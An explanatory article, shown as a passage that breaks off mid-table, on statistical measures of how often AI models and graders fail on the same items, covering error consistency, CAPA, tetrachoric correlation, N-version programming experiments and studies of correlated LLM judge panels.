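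But if one wrong option attracts 80% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each, two models with nothing else in common will match on 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%, of their shared failures. A 60% match rate could therefore come from shared training or from one tempting wrong option. The rate also ignores how often both models fail. It would still be 60% if they had shared five failures and matched on three.

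Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend error consistency in a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice.

Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities that the two models give each answer option. For each question, the two probabilities for each option are multiplied, and the products are added up. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities. Observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions.

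The expected agreement depends on how much probability each model gives to the correct option, on average. Call these averages m₁ and m₂; they play the part that the accuracies play in error consistency. Two unrelated models would agree on the correct option with probability m₁m₂. They would also sometimes agree on a wrong one, and here CAPA assumes that unrelated models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With n options per question, this gives:

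expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the number of options, n, varies between questions, the average of 1 / (n − 1) over the questions replaces the single fraction. Calculating the expected part requires an answer key, unlike the observed part.

When only final answers are available, CAPA assigns a probability of 1 to the option each model chose. On the four-option version of the table, A and B gave the same answer to 140 + 18 questions, or 79%. The expected agreement is 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 / 3, or about 0.617, so CAPA is 0.45. If they had never chosen the same wrong option, CAPA would be 0.22, and if they had always done so when both were wrong, it would be 0.61. Error consistency is 0.57 in all three cases. With two options and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so for CORRECT and FLAWED verdicts it adds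 information only if the probabilities are available.

For free-text answers, Goel and colleagues set the chance of matching on a wrong answer to zero, so the expected agreement is the product of the two accuracies. Someone must then decide when two differently worded wrong answers count as the same.

Goel and colleagues keep the two models' accuracies separate when calculating expected agreement, as error consistency does. Scott's pi, a relative of kappa, averages them first. Their example is a pair of models with accuracies of 20% and 80% on a task with two options. If their errors were independent, the models would agree on 32% of items, but averaging the accuracies first gives 50%, the same as for two models that are each 50% accurate. An observed agreement of 50% would then look like chance for both pairs.

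The probabilities can change the result a great deal. In another of their examples, two models answer two questions with two options each:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, probability of the correct option | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Question 2, probability of the correct option | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both models get the first question right and the second wrong, so error consistency is 1. The observed agreement in CAPA is only 0.61, because both models spread their probability across more than one answer. The expected agreement is about 0.505, so CAPA is 0.21.

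Some of that drop comes from the models' uncertainty rather than from differences between them. Comparing the first model with an exact copy of itself gives a CAPA of 0.49, because the two copies would often draw different answers from the same probabilities. Goel and colleagues intend this, since they want confident agreement to count for more than uncertain agreement. A low CAPA can therefore mean that the models differ or that they are uncertain, and also reporting the version without probabilities would help to separate the two.

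The assumption about wrong options also affects CAPA. Two unrelated models, each right on 40% of four-option questions, should have a CAPA of 0, but the version without probabilities gives 0.16 if their wrong answers follow the 80–10–10 pattern above.

### A continuous trait behind each mark

A wrong mark doesn't show whether a model narrowly missed or had no idea. The tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson proposed in 1900, is an attempt to recover that information. It assumes that each item has a difficulty for A on a continuous scale, and that A fails when the difficulty passes a threshold. B has its own scale and threshold. The method also assumes that the two difficulties together follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve.

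The error rates determine the thresholds. A fails on 20% of items, so its threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the average difficulty. B fails on 25%, so its threshold is 0.67 above. That leaves only the correlation between the two scales unknown. If it were 0, 5% of items would lie beyond both thresholds. The table shows 15%, which requires a correlation of about 0.82.

The tetrachoric correlation is higher than phi because marking each item right or wrong exaggerates small differences. An item may be almost equally hard for both models but fall just short of A's threshold and just past B's, and phi counts this as a full disagreement. Even if the two scales were perfectly correlated, B alone would fail on the 5% of items between the two thresholds. Phi would then be 0.87, the highest value possible with these thresholds, while the tetrachoric correlation would be 1.

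Pearson and his former student Udny Yule, after whom Q is named, argued bitterly over whether such a scale exists. As Ekström recounts, one of their examples was a table of 2,081 smallpox patients, sorted by whether they were vaccinated and whether they survived. For this table, phi is about 0.3 and the tetrachoric correlation is about 0.6. Yule objected that people who have died of smallpox "are all equally dead". Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied that death and recovery stand in for the severity of the attack, which is continuous.

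Pearson's assumption that a continuous quantity underlies each verdict is easier to defend for language models, since a grader that answers CORRECT usually does so with some probability. It is less plausible that this quantity follows a bell curve. Llama 3.3 70B passed every sound solution in the medical set of *FindTheFlaws* and 76% of the flawed ones, which suggests that difficulty falls into two separate clusters. Calculating the correlation within the flawed solutions alone would avoid this problem. The table can't be used to test the bell-curve assumption, because some correlation exactly reproduces any four non-zero counts.

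Ekström proves that, for given error rates, each value of phi corresponds to exactly one tetrachoric correlation, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. He concludes that the choice between them is mostly a matter of preference. That seems right for a single table, but the choice matters when comparing tests of different difficulty. A tetrachoric correlation of 0.82 corresponds to a phi of 0.61 if both models fail on half the items, and of 0.49 if both fail on 5%. Two models can therefore have a lower phi on an easier test even though the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

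### Choosing a measure

The values below are for the correlated table. The rows on wrong answers use the four-option version, in which the two graders gave the same wrong answer on 18 of the 30 items they both got wrong.

| Question | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How often will both models be wrong? | Both-wrong rate | 15% |
| How many of A's errors will B fail to expose? | Shared failures / A's errors | 75% |
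| Do errors coincide more often than the accuracies predict? | Phi or error consistency | 0.58 or 0.57 |
| How close is the overlap to the most that the accuracies allow? | Phi / its ceiling | 0.67 |
| How many independent votes are the two graders worth? | Kish's formula, using phi | 1.3 |
| How much copying would produce this table? | Error consistency, adjusted for unequal accuracies | 53% if A copies B, 62.5% if B copies A |
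| How much do B's odds of being right rise when A is right? | Odds ratio, or Yule's Q | 21 times, or 0.91 |
| When both are wrong, do they give the same answer? | Rate of identical wrong answers | 60% |
| Do the models give the same answers more often than their accuracies predict? | CAPA, without probabilities | 0.45 |
| How similar is the difficulty of items for the two models, if it is continuous? | Tetrachoric correlation | 0.82 |

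## Why two models fail on the same items

Differences in item difficulty alone can make two models fail together more often than their accuracies predict. Suppose half the items in a set are easy and half are hard, and graders A and B each have a 5% chance of error on an easy item and a 35% chance on a hard one. The graders run separately, so once an item's difficulty is fixed, an error by A makes an error by B no more likely. This is called conditional independence.

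Each grader is wrong on 20% of items overall, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. Both are actually wrong on 0.25% of the easy items (0.05²) and 12.25% of the hard ones (0.35²). The average is 6.25%, which gives a phi of 0.14.

The errors overlap because an error by A is a sign that the item is hard. If A is wrong, the item has an 87.5% chance of coming from the hard half, and B's chance of error rises from 20% to 31%.

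The same calculation works for any mix of items. Write a and b for the two graders' chances of error on an item. If the graders are independent on every item, the both-wrong rate is the average of a × b, which equals:

both-wrong rate = average a × average b + covariance of a and b

In the example, both graders' error chances are 15 points below average on the easy items and 15 points above on the hard ones. The covariance is therefore 0.15², or 2.25%, which is the gap between 4% and 6.25%. A wider spread in difficulty has a larger effect and can produce a high phi by itself. If a quarter of the items had an 80% error chance and the rest had none, both graders would still be 80% accurate, but phi would be 0.75.

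### Programs written separately

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a system takes the majority output. The method works best if the programs fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why independent failure is unlikely even if the teams never communicate.

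They imagined a large population of programmers and defined an input's difficulty as the proportion who would write a program that fails on it. Two programs drawn at random from this population have the same chance as each other of failing on any given input, so the covariance in the formula becomes the variance of difficulty. A variance can't be negative, so on average two such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

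Rare errors can still overlap heavily. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small worked example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. Two independently developed programs both fail on 0.37% of inputs, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent, because nearly all the errors fall on a few inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass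 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently. Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases. One of the California programs failed on all 323 cases that one Virginia program got wrong.

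Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem may be harder for everyone, or that compilers and testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They doubted that the specification caused the shared failures, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

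Separate development can produce negatively correlated errors if the teams use different methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case, in which inputs that are hard under one method may be easy under another. If A's hard half were B's easy half in the earlier example, both graders would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75%, of items. That is less than the 4% that independence predicts, and phi would be −0.14.

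Complementary errors are possible, but showing that a particular pair has them takes evidence. Littlewood and colleagues report that the difficulties were positively correlated in the Knight–Leveson data. The difficulties were negatively correlated in another experiment, which used deliberately planted errors and which they considered rather contrived. Using a language model from a different company does not by itself mean using a different method.

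### What makes an item hard for both

A high chance of error on an item doesn't identify the cause. The item may require a long calculation, or both models may have learned the same falsehood. These causes produce different patterns of errors.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that models can reproduce factual errors from their training data, although later training reduces some common misconceptions. Two models that learned from the same text, or were built from the same earlier model, should give some of the same wrong answers, including on questions that unrelated models of similar accuracy get right.

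Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, coming from the same company raised the rate of identical answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate pairs also gave the same wrong answers more often, even after controlling for company and architecture, so those two factors don't fully explain the shared errors. Accurate models may make most of their remaining errors on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key.

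Programs written by a single model show a related effect. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and simulated majority votes among the solutions. Voting achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model wrote all the solutions.

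Even unrelated models can choose the same wrong answer when it looks plausible, but only if they understand enough of the question. *ADAGE* (2026), a benchmark of analogical reasoning, found that models that missed an item tended to choose the same wrong option. In Arabic, options designed as near matches drew 34% of the errors, and options picked at random from other groups drew 27%. In Amharic, where the models performed close to chance, the errors were spread almost evenly.

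Open-ended tasks have tempting mistakes too. The anti-missile specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared failures to this shortcut.

**A common reading of an ambiguous instruction.** In this case the models' answers are consistent with each other and would be right under another reading of the task. The errors appear only where the two readings give different results. Ron and colleagues found an example in the part of the specification on comparing angles. It didn't settle which of two equivalent formulas to use, and with limited numerical precision the formulas gave different answers in borderline cases. Two graders could similarly share a reading of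 "correct" that ignores a missing step as long as the final result is right. (A wrong answer key leaves much the same trace.)

Two models can fail on the same items because both habitually prefer one verdict or position. Errors from such a habit concentrate on one kind of item, as those of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o did on the flawed medical solutions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Wrong verdicts of "contradiction" made up 51% of the errors on items that all nine judges missed, although "contradiction" was the right verdict for only 16.5% of items.

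Gorbett and colleagues measured how much a tendency to say yes can add to the errors two models share. In their own yes-or-no answers, pairs of models jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. The rate fell to 13.3% after the researchers adjusted the threshold so that each model accepted claims only as often as a probe trained on its activations did.

Opposite biases can also make two graders' errors look complementary. If one grader passes everything and the other rejects everything, they never fail on the same item, so the phi coefficient between their errors is −1 and their oracle accuracy is 100%, even though neither can distinguish sound work from flawed work.

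On multiple-choice tests, a model may habitually favor one answer letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" 81% of the time, so it appeared competent on questions whose correct answer was A. The prompt can also create such a habit. Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters of the worked examples placed before each question. Two graders that receive the same prompt could therefore pick up the same habit.

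### Telling the causes apart

Different causes can produce the same correlation. Suppose all the solutions are equally hard, half are sound and half are flawed, and both graders are lenient. Each wrongly rejects 5% of the sound solutions and passes 35% of the flawed ones. This produces the same joint correctness table as the case of easy and hard items, with both graders wrong on 6.25% of solutions. The table is also the same if each grader has a 20% chance of error on every item, but B repeats A's success or failure on 14% of them.

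Splitting the items separates these cases, as long as difficulty is unrelated to whether a solution is sound:

| Cause | Phi on all items | Phi among equally hard items | Phi among sound or flawed items alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the items are harder | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Both graders are lenient | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| B repeats A's result on 14% of items | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

A correlation without such a split does not identify the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, and the correlations are compatible with all of them. Unlikely events would also contribute, because when one happens, every forecaster who sensibly gave it a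 low probability is wrong in the same direction.

**Matching on difficulty** requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the two models' own results. If each model always gives the same answer to an item, its chance of error on that item is either 0 or 1, so a difficulty measure based on those results would only restate them. Difficulty for humans is one alternative, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* it accounted for only about 0.06 of a phi of 0.39. But people and models may find different items hard. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that human raters and LLM judges could agree on the quality of summaries and still differ on which summaries were hard to judge. Some of the correlation left after matching on human difficulty may therefore come from items that are hard only for models.

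Adjusting for difficulty can overcorrect when difficulty is measured from models' results. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares a model's reasoning in different languages, adjusted for how many answers to each question were correct. That count included the wrong answers under study, so the adjustment removed some of the effect, and the paper treats the result as a lower bound. Leaving the two models out of the count avoids this circularity, but if the remaining models learned the same misconception, matching items on difficulty will still hide it.

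Rewording an item tests whether the models misunderstood it. If making an ambiguous instruction explicit corrects both models, they probably misread the original. Asking about the opposite claim can also expose a habit of saying yes. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. A model that says yes to both doesn't hold a firm false belief about the numbers. In 71% to 98% of the errors that two models shared in their own yes-or-no answers, depending on the dataset, both models accepted a claim and its opposite.

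Shuffling the options distinguishes a preference for an option's letter from a preference for its content. Ali gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, so that the correct answer appeared once under each letter, and then looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would explain. The strongest grouping depended on the letter of the correct answer and hardly at all on the question. It also depended heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, so a single model's habit can look like a gap in knowledge that many models share.

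Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed preference among the letters passes this test at most once in 256 questions. Little shared structure remained, and much of it seemed to come from two pairs of near-duplicate models, including Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Changing the answer format can remove a cause of shared errors. If two models choose the same wrong option but both answer correctly when they see no options, the option was probably misleading them. With graders, one can replace "Is this solution correct?" with "Does this solution contain an error?" A grader biased toward answering yes will then reject more solutions, while a lenient one will still pass them. A new format can also make the task harder, so comparisons of error overlap have to account for the change in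 accuracy.

Different patterns of failure can have the same cause. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, more than one programmer forgot the same case when checking whether three points lie on a line. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of the code differed. Nogueira and colleagues read the code of programs with different patterns of failure and found that they often had the same fault.

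Nearly identical errors are stronger evidence of a common origin, but they don't show what that origin is. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of 14,042 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

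## How much models' errors overlap in practice

The broadest measurements come from public leaderboards that keep every model's answer to every question. Kim and colleagues used two, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
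|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong option when both err (average pair) | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong option if both picked at random | 13% | 33% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than they would have by picking at random.

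These rates don't measure how often both models fail. Gorbett and colleagues cite figures showing that the average pair gave the same wrong answer to 17.7% of all the Hugging Face questions and 9.2% of all the HELM ones. The Hugging Face share is higher because models miss more of those questions, even though they match less often when both are wrong.

Unrelated models can also match more often than random picking would predict. In the earlier example with one tempting wrong option, they matched on 66% of the questions they both missed, which is more than the HELM average. Differences in match rates between pairs of models are better evidence of a common origin. Two related Llama models from Meta, one of them a vision model, matched on 97% of the HELM questions they both got wrong.

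*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and higher figure, from 15 models tested on 305 four-option questions. On average, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This may not be comparable with HELM's 60%. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models picking wrong options at random would average 67%, because they would match a third of the time (scoring 100%) and differ the rest of the time (scoring 50%). A question that only one model missed would also score 100%.

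On the same benchmark, the 15 models were right on about 75% of the questions on average. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%.

### More accurate models, more similar errors

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its rate of identical wrong answers when the others stay fixed:

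| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

The last row adds three regression terms, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination of the two. On HELM, which includes the large companies' proprietary models, accuracy matters about six times as much as a shared company. The Hugging Face models are mostly open, and many are individuals' adaptations of the same few base models, so ancestry matters more there. The regression accounts for 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face.

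Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different design. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own band. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which contains hard exam questions, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Average similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which have at most 250 questions each.

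CAPA also goes up when models become more confident, so stronger models could score higher on it without sharing more errors. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because error consistency and the version of CAPA that doesn't use probabilities also rose. A fourth measure, based on the distance between the two models' probabilities, was noisy and stayed flat.

Part of the trend may come from instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Goel and colleagues saw a steeper rise among tuned models than among base models. They also compared a few models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with similar accuracy, including two from the Falcon3 family. One of the two is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and the other uses the Mamba architecture.

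| CAPA between | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 7B | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 7B | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Tuning raised similarity roughly fourfold or more in every row. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning. But the tuned Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama and Mistral as the tuned transformer was, so its different architecture may have lowered the similarity, though one Mamba model is too few to tell.

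These models are now old, but the Colombian benchmark includes newer ones. Its four most accurate models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.AI, formed a tight cluster when Manrique and colleagues grouped models by raw agreement. This measure groups accurate models together even if their errors differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, right on 90.5% and 86.9% of the questions, must agree on at least 77%, while two models that are each right on 58% could agree on far fewer.

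The *FinGREAT* results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra on financial documents are more informative because they include error counts. Each model made 35 errors, and they shared 27, which gives a phi of about 0.75. That is high for two models from competing companies, though it comes from one pair on one task.

### What a panel of graders is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how much errors overlapped across a panel of nine judges from seven companies: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge assessed the same 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the answer key was the majority label among 100 human annotators. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items.

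Phi between two judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with an average of 0.391. Kish's formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The 95% confidence interval is 2.07 to 2.31. Panels of five of these judges were already equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average. If the average phi stayed the same, no panel could exceed 2.56, however large.

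All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, or 5.1% of all items. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, so 29 of those verdicts, or 9.1%, were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, at the same accuracy, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The other eight judges therefore added little, although this is a demanding test of the panel because a person without an answer key wouldn't know which judge to pick.

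Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the judges' output more random hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, with an average phi of 0.456 and 1.94 effective votes. The panel was worth a similar 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, although its majority was right 92.7% of the time. The RewardBench result matters because choosing between responses is a common grading task, while labelling sentence pairs is only loosely like grading.

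Human panels did better by the same formula, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but the comparison is biased in favor of people. Each simulated annotator's label was drawn at random from the item's 100 labels, so the annotators could have nothing in common except the item. Real annotators can also share habits and misreadings of the instructions.

In forecasting, the overlap appears to be larger still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By Kish's formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 on the 414 questions with no sign that the outcome had leaked into training data. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

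Models' errors also overlap when they grade students' work. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen score 996 short answers to science questions. Each model scored every answer three times on five criteria, from 0 to 4, and an answer counted as correct if its average score was 3 or more. Compared with the dataset's official labels, GPT made 154 errors, DeepSeek 159 and Qianwen 169. All three were wrong on the same 89 answers. If their errors were independent, they would all have been wrong on about four.

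Some of that excess comes from a shared tendency to reject correct answers. The error rates imply that 250 of the answers were correct, and GPT rejected 31% of these, DeepSeek 29% and Qianwen 50%. Calculating the expected overlap separately for correct and incorrect answers raises it from 4 shared errors to about 12, which still leaves 77 unexplained.

The cutoff probably accounts for some of the shared errors. Correct answers scored 3.18 on average from GPT, 3.13 from DeepSeek and 2.92 from Qianwen, so a cutoff of 3 is close to the average score for a correct answer, and all three models could reject the same borderline ones. Random variation can't explain much, because each model's scores barely changed between runs. Averaging the three models' scores gave 156 errors, two more than GPT made alone.

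Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error as its rating minus a human's. The errors of an average pair of models from different companies correlated at about 0.65, and coming from the same company added only 0.02, which could be chance. Any quirk in the human's rating becomes part of both models' errors, which pushes the correlation up.

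### How much difficulty explains

A panel can do worse than independent voters would because some items are hard for every judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested this by simulating judges that found the same items difficult but were otherwise independent.

The test sorted the items into three bands by how much the 100 annotators disagreed. Within each band, and for each correct answer, such as "neutral", it measured how often each judge gave each label. It then drew each judge's vote independently from those rates and took the majority. Repeating this 10,000 times for each item gave the expected accuracy if the judges' errors were independent within a band.

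The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time and the real panel 72%, a gap of 22 points. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap. The simulation kept each judge's biases, such as labeling too many pairs as contradictions, so those biases can't explain the gap.

The 6.8% is probably too low, because items within one of the three bands can still differ a lot in difficulty. With ten bands the share rose to 13.5%, and on the other datasets difficulty explained up to about a third. The bands also miss items that are hard only for models.

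The judges' apparent errors may be disputes about the label. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge missed, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the label in the answer key. But the judges' errors also overlapped on clear items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty could explain why stronger models are more alike. Similarity was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, rising slightly for the hardest. But they measured difficulty from the models' own results, which can hide a misconception the models share.

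### Graders from different companies

Choosing graders from different companies, which evaluators often do in the hope of making errors less alike, made little difference in the nine-judge panel. The two OpenAI judges had a phi of 0.437 and the two Meta judges 0.435, while cross-company pairs averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs were all cross-company, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. The gap between same-company and cross-company pairs was wider on RewardBench, at 0.109.

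Keeping only the most accurate judge from each company left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes, compared with an average of 2.09 for panels of seven drawn from the nine. This selection made the panel less independent because it removed GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, whose errors were among the least like those of the other judges.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families, measuring how often both models accepted the same false claim (a shared false accept). They used mass-mean probes, which compare a model's activations with the averages for true and false claims, and logistic regression probes. With mass-mean probes, the average correlation fell from 0.36 for same-family pairs to 0.26 for different-family pairs, but shared false accepts fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With logistic regression probes, the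 correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared false accepts rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula from earlier shows why the gain is so small. The both-wrong rate is the product of the two error rates plus a term that depends on phi, and lowering phi reduces only that term. If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of them at a phi of 0.36 and 8.2% at a phi of 0.26. If the less correlated pair had error rates of 23% instead of 20%, the gain would disappear.

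Something like this happened in the full comparison. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families, where error rates were about the same for both kinds of pair:

| | Mass-mean, same family | Mass-mean, different families | Logistic, same family | Logistic, different families |
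|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.364 | 0.295 | 0.421 | 0.378 |
| Expected from error rates alone | 4.9% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| Added by correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Shared false accepts | 9.8% | 8.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

With mass-mean probes, lower correlation reduced shared false accepts by 1.1 points, and slightly higher error rates added back 0.2. With logistic probes, the two effects cancelled out. Among models of similar size, the one-point reduction was no longer distinguishable from chance, though there were only 72 such comparisons. Shared false accepts ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an evaluator learns far more by measuring a particular pair on labelled items than by knowing which companies made the models.

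### Judges of a different kind

A bigger change is to use a grader that works differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model reads a piece of work and a rubric (a list of criteria), then returns a probability for each permitted answer. Unlike the LLM judges, it doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. The material graded included essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

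Seven of the nine sets of material used ordered levels, such as 1 to 5. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of these seven, 84 in total. The three LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these errors, or 96.0%. For Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%.

The comparison rates were 50.3% for Jev and 47.9% for Decider, based on how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong level to other work with the same criterion and human rating. These rates already include any shared tendency of the judges to be stricter than people, so the excess must come from something about the individual items. Confident errors are an extreme sample, however. Across all of Jev's errors, the excess was between 19 and 34 points in six sets and 9 points in the seventh, a set of essays by English learners.

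Decider was an exception on those essays. The LLM judges were wrong in all 36 of their verdicts on its most confident errors, but in 20 of them they gave an even lower level than Decider had. In those 20 cases, the judges and Decider were both wrong but disagreed, and Decider was closer to the correct level.

In the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on, so the judges may sometimes have agreed on a defensible answer. That can't explain the repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous.

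Using each company's more expensive model changed the overlap little for Jev and somewhat more for Decider. With those models, 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of Decider's were repeated. Shared training is one possible reason for the overlap. Decider's training code uses an OpenAI model closely related to Luna to label artificial examples, but TypeSafe has not disclosed what it trained Jev on.

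Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated what would happen if a decision model graded everything and passed its least confident verdicts to an LLM judge. This would usually cost less than half as much as using the best LLM judge for everything, at the same accuracy. With the three LLM judges they tested, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when they used the human ratings to choose which verdicts to pass on. The decision model's confident errors were not passed on, so they remained, and the LLM judge would have given the same wrong answer on most of Jev's confident errors.

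## What shared failures say about a benchmark

All the overlap figures so far depend on the answer key being correct. When the key is wrong on an item, two good models will both fail that item, which appears in the joint correctness table as a shared failure. Errors in a small share of the key's answers can account for most of the shared failures on a benchmark.

Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of error on any yes-or-no item, their errors are unrelated, and 4% of the keys are wrong. On an item with a wrong key, a correct answer counts as an error and an incorrect one counts as right. The expected counts for 10,000 items are:

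| | Key right | Key wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models match the key | 8,664 | 1 | 8,665 |
| Only one matches | 912 | 38 | 950 |
| Neither matches | 24 | 361 | 385 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

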